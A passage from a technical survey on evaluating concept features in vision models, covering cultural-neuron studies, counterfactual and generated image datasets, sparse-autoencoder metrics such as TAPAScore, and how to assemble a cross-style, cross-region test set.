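Zhao and colleagues studied models that take in images, using questions from CVQA. For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active on the text and image tokens of each culture's questions, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly. Their preferred score is a margin:

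margin = (share of tokens active for the top culture) − (share for the runner-up)

A neuron that is active on 30% of tokens for Irish questions and 10% for the next culture has a margin of 20 points. One that is active on 80% and 79% is more active overall but hardly distinguishes the two cultures. Researchers selected 1% of the neurons for each culture, switched them off and tested the model on new questions about that culture and others. Across three models and 25 cultural groups, this disproportionately reduced performance on questions about the matching culture.

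Testing on the other cultures is a more convincing control than switching off random neurons. The study drew its random neurons from all layers, while the selected ones cluster in certain layers, mostly in the middle and towards the end. Removing many neurons from the same few layers could do more damage whatever they represent, but it wouldn't obviously lower performance on one culture more than on the others.

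However, all the neurons are in the language decoder, and Zhao and colleagues did not record the image encoder. They used English translations throughout, so the neurons are less likely to be responding to a particular language, but the questions and answer options may still contain local names. A neuron could be selective for India because it responds to the name of an Indian sweet in the answers. Showing the images without questions would help to distinguish responses to the images from responses to the text.

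### The same person in different settings

*Cultural Counterfactuals* removes one difficulty of ordinary photographs, which is that the people in them change with the place. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cultural Counterfactuals*, generated pictures of people and used an editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, to place each person in several real scenes. The set has 59,827 images in 10,331 groups, and each group shows the same person in all the settings of one type:

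- six places of worship, such as a mosque and a Hindu temple;
- eight countries;
- homes or streets from three income levels, taken from Dollar Street.

The researchers used photographs for the settings because generated ones were unreliable. Some of their early artificial mosques had Christian crosses.

The set was built to measure bias in what vision-language models write. For example, models were asked what salary to offer the person for a technology job in San Francisco. Among the five models best at recognising the countries, the average offer in German settings was $1,738 above the person's own average, and in Brazilian settings it was $3,118 below. Because the person stays the same across settings, differences in age, gender or race can't explain the gap.

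The scene still changes in many ways at once, unlike in a single-attribute edit. A street in Brazil may differ from one in Germany in its buildings, plants, light and apparent wealth. The salary effect could be a response to the country, to how well kept the street looks, or to both. A test set with rich and poor streets from each country could separate the two influences.

Editing marks are a smaller concern here than in comparisons of originals with edited copies, because every image in a group went through the same editor. Howard and colleagues also regenerated 180 groups of each type with two new random seeds. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL, the salary gap between the four countries with higher offers and the four with lower offers was $5,593 on the original set and $5,632 and $5,426 on the two new sets. Accidental flaws in particular images are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though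 any flaws that the editor always makes in one kind of scene would also appear in the new images.

Each label has about 2,500 to 5,200 images, enough to train a probe for "mosque" or "India" as a setting. Images that share a person or a background belong on the same side of the split, as do restyled versions of one photograph. The shared backgrounds matter most for income. The researchers started with 790 middle- and high-income scenes and discarded 87%, leaving about 100 for roughly 5,000 edited images. Each scene therefore appears about 50 times on average, and a probe could recognise the scenes individually.

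### The stereotype objection

Howard and colleagues kept a scene only if a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, identified its label correctly. This removed many scenes because the model often classified middle- and high-income scenes as poorer than they were. The remaining scenes match how the model classifies wealth, so the set may leave out ordinary middle-income homes in much of the world.

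Howard and colleagues defend the filter's validity by showing that a panel of five models, including newer ones, would have rejected 96.3% of the same income scenes. But models trained on similar web images may share the same prejudice, so their agreement doesn't rule it out. The recorded incomes don't prove prejudice either, because a photograph of a street may not show what its residents earn. Asking people from the countries concerned to judge the discarded scenes would help distinguish between these explanations.

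Generated images can be stereotyped. *GeoDiv* (2026) examined pictures that four image generators made of ten kinds of subject, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. A vision-language model scored how affluent and well maintained the scenes looked, and it consistently rated pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia as poor and run-down. One generator, FLUX.1, made more affluent scenes but with little variety. The scoring model may have rated some scenes as poorer than a person would, as Qwen2.5-VL did with the real photographs.

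Web searches have a similar weakness. A search for "Japanese house" is more likely to bring up tiled roofs and sliding screens than a flat in a concrete block, although many people in Japan live in such flats. A "Japanese" probe fitted on the results may learn to detect tiled roofs, and testing a "house" probe on them reveals little about how it performs on most Japanese housing. CultureBench tried to prevent this by having experts remove stereotyped images and keep details that are appropriate and roughly match real-world statistics. This standard is sensible but hard to apply without figures on how common each detail is.

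How serious the objection is depends on the purpose of the test. To test whether a model connects mosques with terrorism, researchers need recognisable mosques, so typical ones are suitable, but to test whether a "house" feature works in Nigeria, they need ordinary Nigerian houses. Photographs commissioned from residents are the best available source, and GeoDE's cost $1.08 each, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, researchers can afford to check a set of images found by search or generated by a model against a few hundred commissioned photographs of the same objects in the same countries. A feature that scores much higher on the images found by search probably depends on the details that make a place look typical.

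## Generated and edited images with known concepts

In photographs, a concept usually appears in its ordinary surroundings. Using COCO's everyday scenes, Klotz and colleagues matched a sparse autoencoder latent to the label "sports ball" and looked at the four images that activated it most. All four are tennis scenes, but only two clearly show a tennis ball and at least one shows no ball. The latent may therefore respond to tennis and match the label only because most tennis photographs contain a ball, and more photographs from the same source would not settle the question.

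A more direct test uses a counterfactual pair, two images that differ in only one property. If someone removes the ball from a tennis photograph and the latent switches off, the ball mattered, but if the latent stays on, it was not responding to the ball. A latent for small yellow objects would also switch off, so other edits have to rule that out. Editing images also cannot show whether the model uses the latent for anything later on.

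Such changes are easiest to control in drawings made by a computer, which look least like photographs. Collages and edited photographs are more realistic, but they make it harder to be sure that only one thing has changed.

### Drawn shapes

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a program that draws simple shapes, to study how concept activation vectors (CAVs) can mislead. Each image contains several shapes, so a network can't find a striped triangle just by checking that there are stripes somewhere and a triangle somewhere. Each shape has seven adjustable properties: colour, brightness, size, outline, texture, texture offset, and position. Drawing an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older set of rendered 3D scenes.

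The researchers also choose the training images and the classes, so they know which concepts an accurate network has to use. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- one in which every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally common;
- one in which triangles are the only red shapes, though triangles can have other colours too;
- one in which red and triangles always occur together.

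With the balanced data, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the CAVs were slightly similar. When the two concepts always occurred together, the CAVs were almost as similar as repeated fits for a single concept. This is unsurprising because the network's training did not require it to separate the two.

In the version with the partial link, the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" were high for "stripes" and "triangle", as they should be, but also for "red". Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading because the network correctly recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. This shows that the network doesn't need red. But red is still evidence of a triangle here, so the network may have learned to give it some weight, and TCAV would then be right to detect it. Redrawing the test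 images with the triangles in another colour and comparing the class outputs would settle whether the network uses red.

CAVs for mutually exclusive properties often pointed in partly opposite directions. A shape has only one colour, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

Elements also showed that a CAV can depend on position. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid with a vector at each location, and a CAV has the same layout. The norm of the CAV's vector at a location measures how much that location contributes. When stripes could appear anywhere in the example images, the norms, averaged over repeated fits, were about the same across the grid. When the stripes were always on the left, the right side contributed almost nothing. A CAV labelled "striped" can therefore mean "striped on the left" because of where the stripes appeared in the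 examples.

Position-dependent CAVs can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while those for stripes on the right often scored no better than random CAVs, correctly indicating that position mattered to the network. The researchers found similar position-dependent CAVs in an ImageNet classifier after greying out parts of the photographs, but have only preliminary evidence for vision transformers.

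An accurate probe can still give an explanation that changes from one layer to the next. Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

Because the networks learned from the drawings, Elements tests whether a method recovers a known answer, but it can't show which concepts CLIP or DINO represents in photographs.

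### Collages of objects

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) presented the Soft Identifiability Benchmark, which has twelve datasets of 2,000 collages each. Each collage shows four different objects from a fixed set of 9 to 20, such as types of gem. They ran the collages through existing vision models such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, with as many latents as there were objects in the set. Because the objects appear in varying combinations, the presence of one is a poor predictor of another.

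For each object, the score is

accuracy = highest share of collages on which "latent above threshold" agrees with "object present"

where the search covers every latent and every threshold. With DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.80 for a basic sparse autoencoder, 0.81 for one that keeps a fixed number of latents per image, and 0.95 for the design that the paper proposes.

A latent that never fires is a useful baseline for these figures. With 20 possible objects and four in each collage, any one object is missing from 80% of the collages, so this latent would score 0.80. With nine objects it would score 0.56. If the twelve datasets have one of each size from 9 to 20, its average score is 0.71. The ordinary sparse autoencoders would then be only about ten points above the baseline, and the new design 24 points above it.

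The new design, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real data points. Fel and colleagues also report that it learns nearly the same dictionary in every training run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this to identical starting points and leave open whether the design has other benefits, such as the collage scores.

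Klotz and colleagues point out that the collages are less visually rich than real scenes, which may make them unsuitable for testing larger dictionaries. A dictionary with one latent per object is also unlike those people use in practice, which have hundreds or thousands of latents for an unknown number of concepts.

### Birds with unusual attributes

Attributes correlate with species in CUB, so a model can name an attribute just by recognising the species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 realistic generated images of birds with an attribute their species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

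The image generator FLUX.1 tends to draw a normal blue jay whatever colour the prompt specifies, so an ordinary prompt is often not enough to change the bird's colours. FLUX.1 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. To get a blue jay with a yellow crown, the researchers generated two images from the same noise, one with a prompt for that bird and one with a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the two noise predictions where these were most alike. The share they averaged fell from 100% to zero, so the images developed together at first and then separately. The researchers kept only the blue jay image.

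The researchers chose 33 species that FLUX.1 draws reliably, judging by a bird classifier that correctly identified all the test images of them. They also chose 45 attributes that a vision-language model could identify in CUB with at least 90% accuracy, which gave 1,485 combinations. They generated 500 images of each combination and kept the 50 in which the vision-language model detected the attribute with the highest confidence. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the combination. After people checked 40 images of each attribute, 32 attributes and 768 combinations remained.

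In a separate test, people picked the intended attribute for 94.0% of the SUB images. A standard concept bottleneck model detected it in only 40.8%, and in 48.4% it still reported the attribute that had been replaced. The same model was 95.9% accurate on CUB, but the figures aren't directly comparable because most attribute labels in CUB are "no", while the new attribute in SUB is always a "yes".

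Bader and colleagues tested CLIP by comparing each image with the names of all the attributes in a group, such as the possible crown colours. The larger CLIP model chose the new attribute for 45.5% of the images and the species' usual one for 26.8%. Guessing would give 9.3% for each. The test also depends on CLIP's text network, so it doesn't show that the image representation lacks the new colour. Fitting a probe for "yellow crown" on CUB photographs and testing it on SUB could show whether it does.

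However, SUB has no before-and-after pairs. It doesn't include an image of the same blue jay in the same pose with its usual blue crown, and the discarded image shows another bird. If a latent responds differently to a SUB image and a photograph of a blue jay, the cause could be the crown, the pose, the background or the image generator.

### Making before-and-after pairs

Klotz and colleagues made two sets of pairs by editing real photographs with FLUX.2, a newer model that accepts images as input. For synCUB, they supplied a CUB photograph and a second photograph of a bird with the desired attribute. They prompted the model to transfer that attribute to the first bird while keeping its identity, pose and background. Each edit replaces one attribute with another, such as a solid-coloured breast with a spotted one.

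The edits in synCOCO only remove objects, because adding them often produces implausible scenes. Each edit removes every example of the kind of object with the fewest examples in the photograph, or the kind with the larger area if there is a tie.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

A classifier trained on the original photographs checked each pair and flagged it for human review if it misclassified the edited property in either image. For synCOCO, the researchers also inspected all 2,504 pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 903 of them (36%), mostly because part of the object was still visible. Every pair in the final synCOCO has therefore passed a human check.

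The original review of synCUB covered only flagged pairs and removed 130 of them, about 8%. To estimate how many unflagged pairs are faulty, the researchers judged a mix of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged pairs, so this second review was stricter than the first. At least one in ten synCUB pairs may therefore contain a failed edit or an unintended change.

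### Matching several latents to one attribute

Before testing a latent on the pairs, one has to know which attribute it is supposed to represent. Klotz and colleagues take this from the labels on the original photographs. Choosing the single latent with the highest F1 score works badly for attributes that are split across several latents, so they developed fully-binary matching pursuit, which combines latents in four steps:

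1. Find the latent whose on/off pattern best matches the attribute's labels, using a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.
2. Set aside the positive images on which that latent is on.
3. Find the latent that best matches the positive images that remain.
4. Treat the attribute as present if any chosen latent is on, and keep the new latent only if this raises the F1 score.

The search stops when another latent doesn't help or, in the main experiments, after three latents.

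Suppose an attribute occurs in 10 of 100 images. Latent A is on for five of those and no other images, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. Latent B is on for four of the other five positive images and for one negative. The combination "A OR B" is on for ten images, nine of them correct, so its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.9.

The paper's formula for the final score has an AND sign where its algorithm and description both use OR, so the AND is probably a misprint. Requiring both latents to be on would give an F1 score of 0, since they are never on together.

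A larger dictionary contains more latents that match a label by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder of the same size gets with the same method.

### Scoring the response to an edit

The next step is to check whether the matched latents change when the attribute does. For each pair, the researchers record whether any latent matched to the added attribute is on before and after the edit. The result is +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The average over all pairs is Δadd. They calculate Δrem in the same way for the removed attribute, which should be negative. Their targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

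TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

In an example with 100 image pairs, each edit changes a solid breast to a spotted one. The latents matched to "spotted" switch on in 55 pairs and off in 5, so Δadd is 0.50. The latents matched to "solid" switch off in 36 pairs and on in 6, so Δrem is −0.30. The score is Δadd − Δrem = 0.50 − (−0.30) = 0.80.

The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added and Δadd is set to 0. Scores on the two sets are therefore not comparable.

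A latent can respond correctly to an edit and still represent something broader than its label. Klotz and colleagues matched latents to "orange upperparts", but three of the four birds that activated them most were orange underneath. Adding orange to a bird's back would presumably activate these latents, so they would score well. To expose the problem, one would have to add orange somewhere else and check whether the latents stay inactive.

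As a general check of this kind, the researchers measured how often groups of latents matched to untouched attributes switched on or off. The average was 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO. They describe this as low, but on synCUB it amounts to about one in five groups. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, and some from latents that several attributes share, such as one for yellow that serves both "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

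### Metrics that can't detect an untrained autoencoder

A measure of how interpretable an autoencoder is should give a worse result for one that has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues tested this on CLIP representations by comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Their matching scores dropped clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three measures from earlier work did less well:

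- **The MonoSemanticity score**, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, hardly changed on either dataset.
- **The Feature Monosemanticity Score**, which uses a trained predictor to relate latents to attributes, separated trained from untrained autoencoders on COCO but not on CUB.
- **CKNNA**, which measures whether images that are close together in the original representation stay close in the latents, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

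The comparison is somewhat unfair to these measures. The two monosemanticity scores were designed for single latents, but the researchers averaged them over whole dictionaries. CKNNA measures how well the original arrangement is preserved, and random weights can preserve it quite well. The results are still a good reason not to use any of the three as evidence that latents match human concepts.

### Better matches but worse responses

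The main experiments used four types of sparse autoencoder with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on representations from a large CLIP model and a small DINOv2 model. TopK keeps the 32 most active latents for each image, while BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch. Matryoshka learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. The table shows how the bird results for the method that joins several latents changed with the number of latents.

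| Autoencoder | CLIP, match with labels | CLIP, response to edits | DINOv2, match with labels | DINOv2, response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | rises up to 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | rises up to 2,048 | peaks at 256–512, then falls less sharply |
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | similar to the match | peaks at 512 | fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | similar to the match | peaks at 256, drops, partly recovers | highest at the largest sizes |
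| JumpReLU | rises up to 4,096 | fairly stable | rises up to 4,096 | peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |

For every type, matching several latents worked better than matching one. But a larger TopK dictionary can match the labels better while its matched latents respond less reliably to edits, so someone who looked only at the labels would choose a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 latents over smaller ones that respond more reliably.

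On COCO with CLIP, the match with the labels improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off. The response to edits improved over the same range. With more latents, it declined for TopK and BatchTopK, and at 4,096 it also declined for JumpReLU. Matryoshka kept improving up to 2,048 latents, although its scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the decline on COCO was mild.

Among all the CLIP autoencoders, those that matched the bird labels better tended to respond better to edits. On COCO, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for joined latents and negative for single ones. A high match with labels is therefore weak evidence of a correct response to edits in scenes with many objects, where confounds such as the tennis court are common.

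Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their results may not apply to autoencoders trained on more data. CUB is small, and the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on it increased with dictionary size, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. An autoencoder trained on millions of images might make better use of 4,096 latents. The on/off scoring also ignores how strongly a latent activates, so one that drops from very active to barely active counts as unchanged.

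Linear probes on the original representations matched the bird labels much better than any of the autoencoders trained on CLIP. CLIP's representation therefore contains much information about attributes that the autoencoders don't capture in one, two or three latents.

### Concept sets made from text prompts

Researchers can also calculate a CAV from generated images, for example by writing a prompt for striped things instead of collecting 100 photographs of them. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested whether this gives the same results. They collected 3,860 real images of 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and generated 200 images per concept with each of three models: Flux 1.1, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used one fixed prompt for textures and one for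 objects.

They calculated CAVs for four image classifiers, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using the difference of averages. The study has four parts:

1. **Similarity of directions.** They compared the CAV from generated images with the CAV from real ones.
2. **Variety.** They drew two separate groups of images of the same concept and compared the resulting CAVs, using larger and larger groups.
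3. **Importance.** They measured how much each concept contributes to the score of a related class, such as "striped" to "zebra", and compared the results for real and generated examples.
4. **Removal.** They had GPT-Image-1 remove the concept from the class images, then measured how far the importance fell.

| Average result | Real | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the real CAV | – | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.588 |
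| CLIP similarity to real images of the concept | 0.743 | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.708 |
| CLIP similarity within the set | 0.743 | 0.858 | 0.911 | 0.876 |
| Difference from the real importance score | – | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Fall in importance after removal | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The cosines varied widely between concepts and generators. For "cloister", the cosine was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion but 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. For "cast iron", it was low with all three generators, from 0.16 to 0.31. The real and generated CAVs share their negative images, which can make even unrelated directions somewhat similar, so the averages would be easier to interpret alongside the cosine between CAVs for different concepts.

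The CLIP figures suggest that the main problem is a lack of variety. Generated images resemble real images almost as much as real images resemble each other, but generated images resemble each other far more. CAVs from two groups of generated images also agreed more closely than CAVs from two groups of real images, whatever the size of the groups. This probably means that the generator keeps producing similar pictures, so the agreement is less reassuring than agreement between repeated fits would normally be.

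The differences in importance are at least as large as the average effect of removing the concept, which was 0.031 for real examples. The distributions of importance scores also differed significantly for all three generators (p < 0.000001). Removing the concept lowered importance only about half as much with generated examples as with real ones, so a researcher using generated examples would underestimate the effect of the edit.

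Astolfi and colleagues checked the removals by comparing the fall in importance with the fall in the classifier's confidence in the class. The two were correlated (0.656), which they take as a sign that the removals worked. But an edit that damaged the whole image would also lower both, and some concepts, such as "sphere" in a golf ball, are hard to remove without changing anything else. Removing an unrelated concept from the same images would show how much of the fall comes from editing in general.

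The study tests one simple way of generating examples, and more varied prompts might narrow the gap. It examined CAVs only in image classifiers, so the results may differ for CLIP and DINO features.

### What the generator adds

In all these image sets, the generator may leave traces, such as unusually smooth surfaces, that a vision model can detect. It also tends to produce a typical version of whatever the prompt names. Stylised copies of pictures and edits of cultural context have the same weaknesses.

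Editing traces matter most when one image in a pair is a photograph and the other is edited. If a group of latents were off in every photograph and on in every edited image, it would switch on in synCUB whether an attribute was added or removed. Δadd and Δrem would then both be 1, and the TAPAScore would be 0. Editing in both directions therefore cancels this kind of error, provided that each attribute is added about as often as it is removed.

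synCOCO has no such protection, because every edit is a removal. Suppose a latent responds to umbrellas, but only when the picture also has the fine grain of a camera image. If the editor smooths out the grain, the latent will switch off even if the umbrella is still partly visible, and the score will count this as a correct response.

The check on untouched objects is less informative than the average of 0.12 suggests, because most of the 80 kinds of object are absent from any one photograph, and latents that are already off can't switch off. Counting only objects that are present and should remain would be more revealing. If removing an umbrella often switches off the latents for the person who was holding it, the editor is probably changing more than the umbrella.

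A control edit can test whether the umbrella latent responds to traces left by the editor. The same editor could remove something unlabelled of about the same size, such as a patch of litter, and leave the umbrella in place. The latent should stay on if it responds to the umbrella rather than to the editing. Repeating the edits with a different editor would show whether the result depends on one program. Changing only the random seed would not, because any traces typical of that editor would remain.

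None of these controls makes the images more varied. SUB may be especially skewed towards typical forms, because it kept only the images that a vision-language model recognised most confidently. An unusual but correct yellow crown was therefore more likely to be thrown out. SUB was also limited to species that FLUX.1 already draws well. synCUB reduces the problem by copying attributes from photographs of real birds. synCOCO largely avoids it, because the object is always real and the editor invents only the background behind it. Removal therefore keeps real variety better, while adding and removing the same attribute protects better against editing traces.

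Real photographs are the most direct check on both problems. A CAV or probe fitted on generated teapots should also detect photographed ones, including unusual types. For a small number of objects, researchers can also make pairs without a generator, by photographing a table with a teapot on it, removing the teapot and photographing the table again from the same position. The teapot's shadow will disappear too, but nothing else needs to change. If a latent switches off when the image editor removes a teapot but stays on when a person physically removes it, the latent's response to the edited pairs comes from other changes the editor made to the image.

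## How to assemble a test set across styles and cultures

None of the public sets described so far has human-labeled images for every combination of concept, style and region, so researchers who need such a set have to build it. The worked example has 30 concepts, 5 styles and 6 regions, which makes 900 combinations, or cells. One cell, for example, is painted teapots from East Asia. Each cell has 20 images, for a total of 18,000. The styles are photographs, paintings, line drawings, prints and cartoons. The regions, taken from GeoDE, are Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe.

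### State the question

A good question to design a test set around specifies the feature, the concept and the comparisons, such as "Does the latent that best detects teapots in photographs also detect them in the other four styles, and does this hold in all six regions?" "Does the model represent teapots?" is too vague because it specifies only the concept.

Researchers should write down the main comparisons before looking at any results, because a set with many cells produces striking results by chance. Suppose a teapot latent has a true recall of 80% in every style and region. With 20 images in each of the 30 teapot cells, there is a 62% chance that at least one cell will show recall of 60% or less.

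### Decide how many images to collect

For a score p measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a score of 80%, the worked set gives these margins:

| What the score covers | Images | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, one style, one region | 20 | 17.5 |
| One concept, one region, all styles | 100 | 7.8 |
| One concept, one style, all regions | 120 | 7.2 |
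| One concept, all styles and regions | 600 | 3.2 |
| All concepts, one style, one region | 600 | 3.2 |

The formula is only approximate for 20 images. If a feature detects 16 of 20 teapots, a more exact interval runs from 58% to 92%. The set can therefore support claims about teapots in prints or teapots in Africa, but not about printed teapots from Africa. Differences between groups are harder to measure. With 100 images from each of two regions, the margin for the gap between them is about 11 points. The average gap between Europe and Africa for CLIP on GeoDE is 7 points, which would be too small to detect for a single concept.

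The last row of the table is too optimistic because images of the same concept are not independent. A model that has trouble with one dustbin will probably have trouble with others. CLIP's average accuracy on GeoDE was 82.8%, but Ramaswamy and colleagues report only 37.3% for dustbins and 54.1% for medicine. A standard correction replaces n with

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per concept and ρ is the correlation between results on two images of the same concept. If the true score varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 16 points, ρ is 0.16² / (0.8 × 0.2), or 0.16. The 600 images of 30 concepts are then worth about 149 independent ones, and the margin doubles to 6.4 points. The 600 images of a single concept need the same kind of correction if several come from one household or artist.

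The correction also shows the tradeoff between having more concepts and having more images of each. The next table lists three ways to divide 600 images from one style and region.

| Concepts | Images of each | Margin for one concept | Margin for the average concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 7.8 | 13.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 17.5 | 6.4 |
| 120 | 5 | 35.1 | 4.1 |

Having more concepts is better for comparing models in general, while having more images per concept is better for studying a particular feature. The test of Japanese culture in *WAON* (Sugiura, Kurita et al., 2025) has 374 classes with only five images each, largely because searches for more images often returned pictures that didn't match the label, and many classes had few clearly relevant pictures. The 30 × 20 design is a compromise between the two. A researcher studying teapots could collect 100 images for each teapot cell and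 fewer for other concepts.

At published rates, the worked set would cost roughly $24,000, not counting the researchers' time. The 3,600 photographs would cost about $3,900 at GeoDE's price of $1.08 each. Annotators for the GlobalRG benchmark, described in *From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024), received $50 to find pictures of 50 concepts from their own culture and draw a box around each. At that rate of $1 per image, the other 14,400 images would cost $14,400. Annotators also received $0.10 for each box drawn as a check, and three labels for each of the 18,000 images at that rate would add $5,400. The real cost would probably be higher, because a print of a kettle from a particular region is harder to find than a picture in an ordinary web search.

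### Choose and define the concepts

Each concept in a crossed set has to be familiar in all six regions. Researchers can ask people from each region to propose everyday objects separately, then keep the ones that appear on every list. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) took the first of these steps with speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. For each language, five native speakers named 5 to 10 common concepts in each of 18 subject areas, such as musical instruments. The researchers kept the most popular concepts that at least two people had named. About 21% of the resulting concepts were missing from WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, so a list taken from ImageNet would have left them out.

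GeoDE looked for objects that vary between regions. One method was to keep a tag if a classifier could use image features to identify the region of its pictures more than half the time. This is a good way to find failures, but the average regional gap on such objects is probably larger than for household objects in general.

It helps to choose concepts in groups of three that people could confuse, such as teapot, kettle and jug. The other two concepts in a group then supply difficult negatives for the third. Ten such groups give thirty concepts, which is within the limit of 32 suggested earlier for explanations that people have to read.

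Each concept needs a written definition that covers the awkward cases. For "teapot", it might be "a vessel with a spout and a handle, made for brewing or serving tea". The labelling instructions should state that side-handled teapots count and that kettles and coffee pots don't. They also have to cover toy teapots, a teapot printed on a tea towel, and iron vessels that could be either a teapot or a kettle. Giving such pictures a separate "boundary case" label keeps them in the test set but out of the main score.

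### Choose styles and regions, and mark the gaps

As recommended earlier, the worked set defines styles by technique, not by artistic movement. Regions are harder to define, because a French painter may have painted a Japanese teapot that now appears on an American museum's website. The researchers should record where the object comes from, where the maker worked and where they found the image, and decide which of these defines the region. Contributors to SEA-VL, a collection of images from Southeast Asia, similarly stated both where they took a photograph and which country it was relevant to (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025, *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*).

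Some cells will stay empty; for example, there may be no prints of a recent household appliance from a region where printmaking has been rare. The records should distinguish combinations that probably don't exist from those the researchers failed to find. Dropping concepts that lack images can skew the set. Liu and colleagues discarded concepts with fewer than eight valid images, which removed 10 of 88 Swahili concepts and 11 of 90 Turkish ones but none of the 94 Chinese ones.

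Empty cells can also distort averages. Suppose a feature detects 50% of teapots in prints and 90% in the other four styles in every region. A region with all five styles averages 82%, while a region without prints averages 90%. Comparing the two regions only on the styles they share removes the false gap.

Generated images are a poor way to fill gaps in the test set. Cahyawijaya and colleagues had four image generators depict Southeast Asian food, landmarks and traditions, and asked people to rate the images for correctness on a three-point scale. The best model scored 1.42 for food, while real photographs scored close to 3. Newer generators may do better, but their images would still need the checks described for edited images and would need to be scored separately.

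### Find images with a known origin

The most reliable way to get photographs is to have people take new ones for the test set. GeoDE's workers took theirs in an app with the phone's location switched on. They could submit up to three pictures per object type, each of a different object. Only 0.78% of the images contained information that could identify someone.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared collecting volunteers' own pictures with filtering images from the web. The volunteers took 85 days to supply about 10,000 pictures, at least 89% of which were culturally relevant. Web filtering took four days, and about 85% of the resulting images were relevant. The researchers recommend web filtering for large training sets and volunteers' pictures for difficult test sets.

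Another reason to avoid their filter for a test set is that, like the filters for SUB and CulturalBind, it probably removes unusual examples. It keeps web images that an image encoder places close to a set of reference pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the images. Relying on contributors introduces a different bias, since far more pictures came from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia. The organisers gave extra credit towards co-authorship for images from countries where they expected few contributors. A fixed quota for each cell would limit the imbalance more directly.

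Paintings, prints and cartoons mostly have to come from existing collections. Searching in local languages helps, because pages written in a region show different things from translated pages. Shi and colleagues restricted their searches by location and used both native and translated keywords. *WAON* provides indirect evidence that where the pages come from matters. Further training on image–text pairs from Japanese web pages raised a SigLIP 2 model's accuracy on the Japanese test from 87.8% to 95.1%, while training on English pairs with translated captions lowered it to 76.8%. The advantage remained in experiments that matched the amount of data and the filtering.

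Local pages also contain more writing, so a model could recognise a packet of tea, for example, from the word on it. For CulturalBind, Nikandrou and colleagues had GPT-5.2 remove pictures that contained the concept's name, and later discarded another 96 by hand because they were ambiguous.

The licence of a collection may not apply to the pictures in it. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) combined nine sources into a training set for image generators. The licence they list for one source, Megalith-10M, covers only the metadata. They blocked known stock-photo sites and removed images with likely watermarks, but warn that such filters are not legal clearance. Recording a licence for each image is feasible for a set of 18,000. Where the licence allows, it is also better to distribute the image files than a list of links. Cahyawijaya and colleagues collected 2.1 billion image links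 and could download only about 60% of the pictures.

### Match the negatives

Negatives should match the positives in everything except the concept. For a painting from West Asia of a teapot on a kitchen table, a good negative is a painting from West Asia of a kettle or jug on a kitchen table. The negative should also come from the same kind of source, because a classifier can easily tell photograph collections apart. The earlier calculation with paintings and photographs shows how much an unmatched style can inflate a score.

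With ten groups of three concepts, each teapot cell has 40 difficult negatives in the same style and region, and 540 easier ones. The researchers then need to check the backgrounds. If most teapots are on tables and most kettles are on stoves, they should look for some teapots on stoves and kettles on tables. They should also keep some pictures that show both objects. *WAON* excluded images that contained objects from other classes, which makes classification fairer but removes the images needed to test whether a feature can tell two objects apart in the same scene.

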